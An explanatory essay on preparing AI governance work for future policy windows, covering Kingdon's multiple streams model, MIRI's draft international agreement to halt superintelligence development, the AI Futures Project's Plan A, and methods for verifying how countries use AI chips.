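# Preparing AI alignment and governance work for a future crisis or policy window

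## What it means to prepare work for a policy window

Some people who work on the risks of advanced AI write proposals that nobody in power currently wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drafted an international agreement to halt the development of AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, when no governments were negotiating one. Other groups design methods for checking what a rival country runs in its data centres, or safety techniques that AI companies currently have little reason to pay for. They expect that an event, perhaps an accident, an election or a frightening new capability, will lead a government or a company to look for such work, and that it will help a great deal if the work already exists.

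Readiness work is research, drafting or engineering that people do now for use when a later event creates demand for it. An organisation's theory of change is its stated account of the steps from its work to the outcome it wants. In readiness work, one of the middle steps is an outside event or condition, called the trigger, that must occur before the work can lead to that outcome. The adopter is whoever has the power to put the work into effect, such as a legislator, an agency, a government or an AI company. Uptake means that an adopter uses the work, rather than just praising or citing it.

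The trigger that people in AI safety discuss most is a "warning shot", an alarming AI event that falls short of irreversible catastrophe but could change what decision-makers believe or do. *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term only for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a worse one by making people more worried. It calls milder events, even a persuasive book, "warning signs", though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters in practice because a group that waits for a global catastrophe is waiting for something much rarer and worse than the bad test result that would prompt another group to act.

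A policy window is a limited period in which decision-makers can adopt a measure that was politically impossible before. An election may open one even if there has been no alarming AI event, or "warning shot", and a warning shot may change nothing.

### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of the window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* examined how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, working out the options and choosing one as separate streams, which can run in any order. He rejected the textbook account, in which these steps happen in sequence, with officials working out the options and the policymaker picking the best one.

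The problem stream holds everything that competes for policymakers' attention, which shifts abruptly from one issue to the next. A condition can enter the stream through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or what Kingdon called a focusing event, a crisis or disaster that makes people notice it.

The policy stream contains the proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts circulate ideas, object to them and revise them, a process Kingdon called softening. The ideas that survive tend to be technically workable, consistent with the specialists' values, tolerable in cost, acceptable to the public and at least plausible to elected officials. Cairney (2018) writes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that this process takes years or decades for major changes.

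The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want, and what officials take the national mood to be.

Big changes need all three streams to meet, and usually someone has to push them together. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone with the knowledge, tenacity and luck to attach a favoured solution to a problem while people care about it. The case for readiness work follows almost directly, because once the window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Attention will have moved on before the softening is done.

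A crisis acts mainly on the problem stream. It can move a neglected issue to the top of the agenda in a day, but it cannot replace years of softening, and it does not change who sits in the legislature. It may affect politics by shifting the national mood, but Kingdon thought that in many cases only a change of government, or of the balance of power in Congress, would give policymakers the motive to act. So an organisation that prepares a proposal and waits for a warning shot has supplied the policy stream and hopes that events will supply the problem stream, but it mostly leaves the politics to luck or to other people. It may also be waiting for the wrong kind of event. Cairney points to a quantitative study of Canadian politics in which elections were the most frequent source of windows, and elections are much easier to plan for than accidents.

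The streams are less independent than the metaphor suggests. Policymakers do not like to dwell on problems they cannot solve, and Cairney and Zahariadis take from Kingdon the point that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution already exists. If so, a published proposal can help sustain attention to a problem before any window opens, which is a decent argument for circulating drafts early instead of waiting for a window.

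The model gives good grounds for thinking that a major reform usually needs preparation, but almost none for thinking that preparation is enough. *Alive and Kicking at 40*, by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, counts 645 English-language journal articles from 2000 to 2022 that applied the model, and reports that the vast majority of such work consists of case studies. For decades the model had no general, testable hypotheses. Its central hypothesis now is that a change in the agenda becomes more likely when a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. Many issues, however, reach the agenda without becoming policy. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, describes a later version of the model in which a first window produces a proposal and a second determines whether it becomes policy. Vetoes and party numbers matter a lot in the second window. In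 Kingdon's own account, most windows close before anyone has used them.

The normal rules of softening stop applying in rare crises that discredit both the old ideas and the people who held them. Cairney notes these crises, which the political scientist Peter Hall identified in Britain. This exception matters for the more radical AI proposals, such as an enforced stop to AI development. That proposal has had little ordinary softening, so its backers need either a long campaign or such a crisis.

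Kingdon also studied governments, while some readiness work is meant for AI companies. His model may still apply to companies, because he built it on a 1972 theory of how organisations make choices, in which solutions can exist before anyone finds a problem for them to solve. But later evidence on the model comes overwhelmingly from public policy.

Kingdon left mostly open the question of why so little happens for so long. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed it in 1993 with their punctuated equilibrium theory, which describes long periods of small adjustments broken by short bursts of large change. During the quiet periods, a settled group holds what they call a policy monopoly. In Signé's summary, the monopoly covers both how people define the issue and which institutions handle it. Policymakers under-react as signs of trouble accumulate. Then newcomers gain access to a place where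 decisions are made, the monopoly breaks, and policymakers may over-react. If this is right, indifference to a proposal today is weak evidence about its reception in five years, which is encouraging for anyone doing readiness work. But the people making decisions during the burst may not be the ones with whom the organisation spent those five years building relationships.

### The chain from draft to use

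Every readiness pathway assumes six things, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. A usable product exists.
2. A suitable event occurs in time.
3. The people who matter read the event as a reason for this product.
4. An adopter knows the product and trusts it.
5. The product is still valid.
6. It does better than what the adopter would have improvised.

Suppose a small nonprofit wants a law that lets a regulator stop a dangerous training run, the long computation by which a developer produces a new AI model. A two-page statement of principle is not yet usable. Cairney describes how people in the UK were enthusiastic about "prevention" policy, which meant moving public services from reacting to problems towards preventing them early, but discussed much less how to do it. The result was often too vague to put into practice. A window can open for a broad idea and close before anyone has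 settled the specifics. If the nonprofit's draft leaves out who measures the danger, what evidence suffices and how a company can appeal, a sympathetic legislature may well only promise to look into it.

The nonprofit has no control over the next step, which is the event itself. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research on focusing events and found that many disasters mobilise few people, and that nobody can predict which ones will mobilise more. Windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates rather than after a single event, and they stay open only while the public and the media are paying attention. That suggests planning for a series of incidents, since a later one may open a window when earlier ones did not. Being ready in time is also a stricter requirement for AI than for floods or oil spills. If the first event that persuades everyone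 is the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent, the draft is worthless. This limits which events could serve as effective warning shots.

Advocates also have to compete over how an event is interpreted. DeLeo and colleagues give the discouraging example of school shootings in the United States, which capture attention and agenda space but do not often change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested and rival advocates flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. If an AI system broke into a hospital network, people could reasonably conclude that regulators need the power to stop training runs, which would help the nonprofit. But they could just as reasonably conclude that hospitals need better security, or that the country needs stronger defensive AI as fast as possible, which would mean more training runs.

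Someone with power then has to choose this draft over others. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, thinks AI safety advocates are weakest here because they have proposals, but legislative staff do not already know and trust the people behind them. Industry has built far more of these relationships, with more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists by gabsherm's count. The post also claims that the text of several American crisis laws, including the 2008 bank rescue, grew out of relationships inside government, but it provides no documents for those cases, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis. If it is right, outside nonprofits are at a disadvantage, and their best route may be to get an insider to adopt their draft well before the crisis.

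Even a trusted draft has a shelf life, meaning the time that prepared work stays usable as AI technology, law and politics change. If the nonprofit defined a dangerous training run by how much computing power it used, and developers then learned to reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, the law would miss runs it was meant to cover. A short shelf life conflicts with the softening Kingdon describes, which takes years for a major proposal. AI changes from month to month, so a draft that has had time to become acceptable may describe a technology that nobody uses any more. Updating the draft helps, but it takes away some of the familiarity that made the draft acceptable.

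The value of prepared work depends on what officials would have improvised without it, and this comparison is easy to forget. Sometimes a competent draft could easily do better. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing institutions, with no review of whether existing policy works. But officials in a hurry have their own drafting staff and can copy laws from other countries. If they would have arrived at much the same statute six weeks later, the nonprofit's years of work saved only six weeks. That might matter a great deal in a fast emergency, but in most circumstances it would not.

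The first five conditions settle whether anyone uses the work, and if any one of them fails the draft stays on the shelf, however good it is. The comparison with improvisation settles whether using it was worth anything. Failure there is harder to spot, since the adopter takes up the work, the organisation reports a success, and the world is roughly where it would have been anyway. In symbols, for a single window:

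expected value = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × (outcome with the prepared work − outcome with the improvised alternative)

Here each p is the probability of one condition given that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives every condition an 80% chance ends up with about a 33% chance of use. At 70% each, it is 17%. These inputs are illustrative, and multiplying five fractions will produce a small number. The calculation also covers only one window, and a draft that stays valid could be used in the next. Even a 17% chance of improving the response to a very large danger could be an excellent use of a few salaries. But a readiness project can't be judged by the quality of its draft alone, because even a brilliant draft is unlikely to be used if there is only a 5% chance that any adopter has heard of it.

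### Working now, waiting, and making the window

Readiness work competes for people and money with other ways of influencing AI policy. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, a November 2025 opinion piece by Jess Whittlestone for the AI news outlet Transformer, sorts these options. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote it when government interest in AI safety was low. The UK had hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but the Paris meeting in the same series in early 2025 was called an "AI Action Summit". US vice president JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

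One approach is to try to bring about a policy window by raising political interest through better arguments to decision-makers or the public. This assumes that important groups would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone considers reasonable up to a point.

Another approach is to take political interest as fixed and find proposals that reduce AI risk while genuinely serving something governments already want. Whittlestone's examples include AI-assisted vaccine development, which appeals to governments keen on innovation and could limit the harm from an engineered pathogen, and better government capacity to monitor AI capabilities. These proposals are meant for adoption now and don't depend on a crisis, so the people making them find out fairly soon whether governments will accept them. However, they can propose only what is politically feasible today, and Whittlestone warns against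 introducing safety measures under some other pretext.

The remaining path is readiness work in the strict sense, which means accepting that interest rises and falls, and writing blueprints for regulation that is not politically feasible today so that they are ready when interest returns. Whittlestone thought an upturn might come within months, and one came in 2026.

Whittlestone counts "crisis preparedness" as work for adoption now, which seems right even though the term suggests a blueprint. A government that writes an emergency plan for AI-enabled attacks on its power grid has already agreed to the plan and only has to carry it out when the attack comes, whereas no one has yet agreed to a blueprint for regulation.

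People doing readiness work don't get the usual political feedback while they wait. When a bill fails in committee, its sponsors at least learn something about who objected and why. A proposal that nobody is considering can't be voted down, so its drafters can believe for years that it is nearly ready. They also depend on people doing the other kinds of work. Whittlestone would like to see all three paths pursued at once but calls that a long shot for any single organisation, so some division of labour is likely. The nonprofit with the draft law may do its own part well and still find, when the window opens, that nobody has explained to legislators why a training run might need to be stopped.

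## Pause plans and draft agreements

The two most developed plans for stopping or slowing AI development come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow that work down together and reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) around 2040.

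### MIRI's strategy and the off switch

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication because its leaders no longer expected the technical work to succeed in time. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to persuade the public and politicians of the danger, rather than simply wait for a warning shot to do so. Meanwhile, MIRI's technical governance team works out what a persuaded government could do.

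The team does not expect governments to go straight to a halt. In a 2025 research agenda, two of its members, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, proposed first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development later. Governments could build the switch without committing to use it, and even one that doubts the danger might want to know where the world's AI chips are. Barnett and Scher compared four possible futures and preferred an off switch followed by a halt. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* explains that they chose this path because it depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. But the difficulty of the conditions matters more than their number, and an agreement between the United States and China would be very hard to reach.

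*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists steps that governments could take now towards the switch: tracking chips, funding research into controls built into the chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and refraining from building secret data centres. These requests are much smaller than a halt, and a government can accept or refuse them today, which gives MIRI some of the political feedback that people doing readiness work usually lack.

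### The draft agreement

The main product is a draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. It has a preamble and fifteen articles, with notes on why the drafters chose the terms and which arms control treaties they borrowed from. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and update the rules.

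The central limits apply to training. The drafters measure them in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs while it trains a model:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must hand over their code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
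- Above 10²⁴, the agreement bans training, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- For models that existed before the agreement, the ban on further training starts at 10²³.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation, and the drafters estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. The agreement would let people keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

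Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking force, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could train minor models, but reaching the ceiling of 10²⁴ would take about two years.

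Scher and colleagues think governments could find 10,000 chips in one place fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The rule therefore covers clusters hundreds of times smaller than those governments could be confident of finding.

The limits would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research into training across scattered chips, and the design of better AI chips. An office in the technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban, while applied research in fields such as drug discovery would stay legal. Each country would have an agency to penalise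 violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers. The drafters consider this feasible partly because the top AI companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers. They admit that a few people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice, and success by such a group would damage the agreement most.

Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, Article XII lets a member take "protective actions" against any country, member or not, when credible evidence shows that someone there is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would agree in advance not to treat them as aggression. Many treaties leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues want this one in writing because they think clear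 consequences deter better. Countries outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might well treat a strike as an act of war.

The draft deals less well with cheating by its two leading members. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country veto an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and, in the worst case, on protective actions against a nuclear power.

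A country may withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, wording the drafters took from older treaties. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face protective actions after leaving. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would therefore have a strong reason not to give notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

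Officials could start editing this text immediately. Most of the gaps are in the technical annexes, which still need an exact definition of an AI chip, a list of chip-making equipment, methods for monitoring training runs and factories, and a procedure for destroying chips. The list of approved training techniques also doesn't exist yet. The drafters deliberately left these details for later, as the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements. But in a crisis, the annexes could take longer to negotiate than the articles because they determine which companies and factories bear the cost.

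Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement for the American and Chinese governments to adopt. They say the political will does not exist, and they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, but they don't say what event would lead to that understanding. As a partial answer, they sketch six stages, beginning with joint declarations and information sharing, so that governments could take easier steps before harder ones.

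The drafters thought the agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but warned that technical progress could weaken it. For example, if the computation needed to train a comparable model falls to a third of its previous level each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the training ceiling by spring 2026, about fifteen months after R1's release. A government that copied the 2025 limits today would therefore get a looser agreement than the drafters designed. The technical body could lower the limits, but that would mean searching for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

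Models that are dangerous merely to run would be a bigger problem, because the draft mainly restricts training. It does so on the judgement that models available in August 2025 could not do much to help create superintelligence. Once models can do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control what people use them for, which would take far more invasive monitoring. The draft's judgement soon became outdated. By July 2026, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies were asking the US government to support tools for pacing "automated AI development".

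### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed story of the years to 2040, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group was known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene.

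Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, sets out the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming developments convinces the US government that it has lost control of events, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts, partly because it shares the fear and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Other countries join later and get a share of the benefits but little say.

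In the scenario described by *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, an unofficial digest, the world first pauses all new training runs temporarily while two governments negotiate a fuller regime. Developers resume training larger models in January 2030, below a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same rate. Companies must also open their research to outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

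In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Companies run these systems in heavily guarded data centres and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment, medicine and most other problems. This is slow only compared with what the authors expect otherwise. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, GDP could still double every year during the slowdown. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems share their goals, they give the systems the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Human governments keep control of ordinary policy, and the AI systems go on to develop superintelligence when they judge it safe.

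Plan A names a rough trigger, alarming developments that Alexander calls "Mythos moments" after an Anthropic model. Alexander explains that the group released the plan so that a plausible one would be ready when a crisis came. The authors invented a wise American president to adopt it. They tried to make China behave realistically but chose to assume American foresight. One reader of the follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asked whether the plan was to persuade Donald Trump or to wait for the 2028 election. The authors also expect fierce opposition from the leading AI companies, but because they assume a far-sighted government, they don't work out how it would win. That may be reasonable in a vision of the future, but it omits most of the political obstacles that readiness work has to overcome.

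The scenario comes with more than a dozen supplements on verification, covert projects, economics and other matters, but it is still a long way from an agreement. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal, with a lot of detail on making computing power visible and on each side's ability to destroy the other's, but no real procedures for making decisions together. The follow-up post adds a long list of unfinished work, including the design of an American regulator, a way to cap robot production, a concrete standard for limiting AI persuasion, and a decision on whether the deal should allow AI superweapons. The group would also like someone to analyse how the Chinese Communist Party would see such a deal, which is a large gap because the plan depends on China's consent.

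The plan's usefulness depends on when the crisis comes. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so only the crude pause would be available if the crisis came sooner. China would have less reason to sign if it caught up with the United States. The plan also relies heavily on controlling computing power. The project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in the computing power available for research would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If progress depends less on large experiments than the project believes, the same controls would slow progress less. And because companies publish their algorithms under the plan, any covert project would have access to them.

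### Ranking plans by political will

The "A" comes from a ranking of plans by how much political will they require. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) described five plans, from A down to E, and tied the higher ones to the time they would give people for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project kept the first four letters, changed some of their meanings, and added a Plan S.

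| Plan | Greenblatt, 2025 | AI Futures Project, 2026, as Alexander describes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work | "Agreement": the leading countries slow down together and raise capabilities carefully over a decade or two |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | "Belligerent": one country sabotages its rival to gain time |
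| C | A leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | "Company": the leader pauses for one to six months |
| D | A small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power | "Default": nobody takes any particular action |
| S | Not included | "Stop": the leading countries stop raising capabilities, and superintelligence comes much later or never |

The definitions of the plans have changed, so a risk estimate for "Plan B" or "Plan D" means little unless one knows whose plan it is. The AI Futures Project has estimated the risk of plans A to D but not of Plan S, a late addition, so its figures can't be used to judge whether slowing down is safer than stopping. When the AI companies' employees published their letter in July 2026, Kokotajlo became more optimistic that the world would follow one of the better plans. Alexander calculates that this raised his estimate of humanity's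 chance of survival by a few percentage points. That figure is the product of two sets of guesses, but it shows how much these forecasters think depends on political will.

The ranking is more useful for deciding what to prepare. MIRI's agreement is a version of Plan S, and like Plan A it is nearly useless if there is only enough political will for Plan B or C. A company with a lead of a few months needs safety techniques it can apply at once rather than a treaty. The off switch is useful in more cases, because a country would need much the same chip tracking and inspection to carry out either Plan A or Plan S.

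### The dispute over an exit plan

Plan A expresses some sympathy for a halt but doubts that it would last. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after ten years, the race would resume with better chips and perhaps worse relations between the powers. A long halt would also give covert projects time. Plan A estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, which is reassuring for a ten-year plan but much less so for a fifty-year one. It therefore proposes that governments use the agreement to reach safe superintelligence while the agreement still holds.

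Scher and colleagues suggest keeping a halt in place until there is an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, an expert consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could always shorten it. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also distrust Plan A's central shortcut of having AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build.

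The distrust seems reasonable, but the most important exit conditions are vague. Researchers can't build a record of aligning superintelligence while the law forbids anyone to come close to building it, so leaders would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Amendments need consensus on the Executive Council, so either power could prolong the halt indefinitely by denying that the conditions have been met. Some supporters of a halt would probably see that as an advantage.

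Plan A's deal could also collapse, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates this as a bigger and more underrated risk than covert projects. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised the plan for piling up "dry tinder", a huge stock of computing power that countries could quickly turn to AI research if the rules broke down. The scenario's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each would destroy its chips rather than let the other capture them. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this. MIRI's draft also leaves chips in existence, but if it collapsed, the world would have less capable models than under Plan A.

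The project offers a fair test, quoted in the unofficial digest, for choosing between a halt and Plan A. People should prefer a halt if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI would add little to safety or too much to risk. They should prefer Plan A if they expect the deal to be unstable and think more capable AI would be both helpful and safe. Nobody has good numbers for either question, and the project lists how often such deals break down among the things it still needs to study. START and the Iran deal suit its case, while MIRI can point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970.

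The disagreement also matters less at the start. The AI Futures Project's preferred version of Plan S stops progress for several years while the world plans how to resume, and Plan A also opens with a pause. A government in a crisis could stop new training runs and start tracing chips before deciding whether to resume in 2030 or 2050. Settling early who makes that decision would still be wise, because once a pause begins, companies losing money from it will push to resume under whatever rule exists, or push for a rule that suits them if there is none.

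### Are the plans ready to use?

Chatham House, a London international affairs think tank, has set out what an "off-the-shelf" agreement needs for governments to use it after a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States led the drafting of a full text years before enough countries were willing to adopt it.

The first requirement is a fixed core, meaning that states already agree on the main obligations, the wording, the means of implementation and, in general terms, how to handle compliance and enforcement. MIRI's draft has wording for nearly all of this, while Plan A has a clear outline but no settled procedures. Neither has agreement among states, which is the hard part, and a nonprofit can't secure that agreement just by writing a good text. The governments behind the Kigali draft were already negotiating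 within an existing treaty and could try out ideas in informal talks without committing themselves.

Chatham House also wants modular parts that governments can match to the crisis at hand and adjust later. MIRI's draft meets this aim fairly well. Its technical body can change thresholds and definitions quickly, and the drafters expect that governments would in practice divide the contents among several agreements. But some of the parts depend on each other. If negotiators drop the research restrictions to win votes, the training limits lose two-thirds of their force each year. Plan A has a similar dependency, because it relies on open research to build trust and spot dangers. It leaves open whether a version with "filtered" transparency would win support more easily and still keep many of the benefits.

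The last requirement is that the countries carrying out the agreement be ready to use established enforcement mechanisms, with or without new ones. Both plans can draw on export controls, sanctions and national intelligence agencies. MIRI's drafters model their inspections on those for nuclear and chemical weapons, but the technical body that would coordinate them does not exist, and it would need staff, money and a legal basis before it could inspect anything. Plan A depends on joint audits and on data centres abroad that its two parties have yet to build.

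The register of AI chips, which appears in both plans, comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Governments could start it with sales records and the export control offices they already have, expand it as they learned more, and put off the argument about how a halt should end. The register would only show a government where to send an order to halt, and would not itself stop anyone from training a model.

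## Verification methods developed before an agreement

A register of chips would show the United States and China where to send inspectors, but neither country is likely to stop training its best models just because the other has promised to. Each would want verification, meaning methods for checking that the other party to an agreement is complying.

Verification is probably the strongest candidate for readiness work. Lawyers can redraft a treaty article overnight if they have to, but a policy window may last only a few weeks, which is too short to design a monitoring device, let hostile experts attack it, manufacture it and install it in a rival's data centres.

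A lack of verification can also block an agreement that both sides want. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but don't because neither can count on the other. The report gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which followed new ways of verifying missiles that had widened the range of deals Washington and Moscow could realistically make. If AI is similar, verification research could help create a policy window as well as prepare for one.

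People in the field disagree about how much early work on verification would help. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a Berkeley workshop where about 40 researchers, engineers and others discussed what to build. Some argued that fear of a rival is the most common reason people give for racing ahead, and that verification addresses that fear directly. Others thought governments currently want to go fast anyway. The second group seems right about today's governments, but readiness work is meant for a government that has changed its mind, and the lack of a monitoring system could then be the main obstacle.

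Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement once technology, leaders and relative power have changed. This is a good argument against relying on verification alone, but a much weaker one against developing it, since few rivals would sign an agreement without it.

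### Where the chips are

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Computing power is the easiest to check because chips are physical objects. MIRI's *Summary* of a November 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart starts with locating the chips.

A simple way to verify an agreement is to send inspectors to data centres, much as the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties. The inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Governments could begin almost immediately with current technology, but they lack the right to enter the data centres.

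A chip could also report its own location by exchanging messages with several servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the time each reply takes puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server, and several such limits together give a rough position. The *Compute Policy* page of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, presents a design that could work on existing chips and help enforce American export controls. But governments are stronger opponents than smugglers, and MIRI thinks an international agreement would need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

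Neither method finds chips that a country never declared, so other countries would depend on sales records, satellite images and their intelligence agencies to find them. In an interview about Plan A, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). On that estimate, most of the verification problem is at declared sites, and checking what happens inside them is harder than finding undeclared chips.

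### What the chips are doing

Most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one, so a government that has counted a rival's chips still doesn't know whether the rival is obeying a limit on training. An inspector who could read everything on the machines would know, but would also see trade secrets, customers' conversations and perhaps military work. No government would accept that, so most of the research is about proving a claim about a computation without revealing the computation.

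Indirect measurement is the least intrusive method. Chips exchange much more data when training a large model than when answering users' questions, so power use and network traffic give some indication of what a data centre is doing. Governments could also limit the connections between chips. The verification plan for *AI 2040* proposes removing the fast network that links racks of chips and capping traffic on the slower one, so that a data centre could still serve customers but would train models very slowly. It also proposes wiping the machines' memory periodically. These measures need no access to anyone's data, but MIRI warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against a determined cheat, especially as algorithms improve and developers get better at training across scattered sites.

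Recording the work and re-running samples of it would give much stronger evidence. The most detailed recent design is a June 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes roughly this procedure:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the data that pass between a group of AI machines and the outside.
2. The taps turn the data into hashes, short strings that would come out differently if anyone changed the data. Only the hashes go to the inspecting country, while the data centre's owner keeps the data.
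3. Later, the inspecting country picks some hashes at random and requires the owner to produce the data behind them.
4. The owner feeds those data into a small, sealed computing cluster on the same site. The cluster checks them against the hashes, re-runs the work with the model that the owner declared, and compares the results.
5. Only a short answer in an agreed format leaves the cluster, for instance that the work followed the rules.

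Neither country trusts the other's chips, which makes it hard to choose whose computers do the checking. Cankaya would use at least three clusters from separate suppliers, one trusted by each country and one by a third party, and compare their outputs before releasing anything. The powerful machine that repeats the work would not be given the owner's claimed result, so it could match that result only by doing the computation. A much simpler machine, which is easier to secure, would make the comparison. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the taps, where processors that are not mutually trusted double-check the hashes.

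Sampling keeps the cost down. If an inspector checks a random share *s* of all workloads and *n* of them break the rules, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the inspector checks one workload in a thousand, a country that runs 1,000 forbidden workloads has a 63% chance of getting caught, and one that runs 5,000 has a chance above 99%. A large training run involves many separate computations, so light sampling could be enough. This calculation assumes that the taps record every workload and that the checkers recognise violations, which are the difficult parts.

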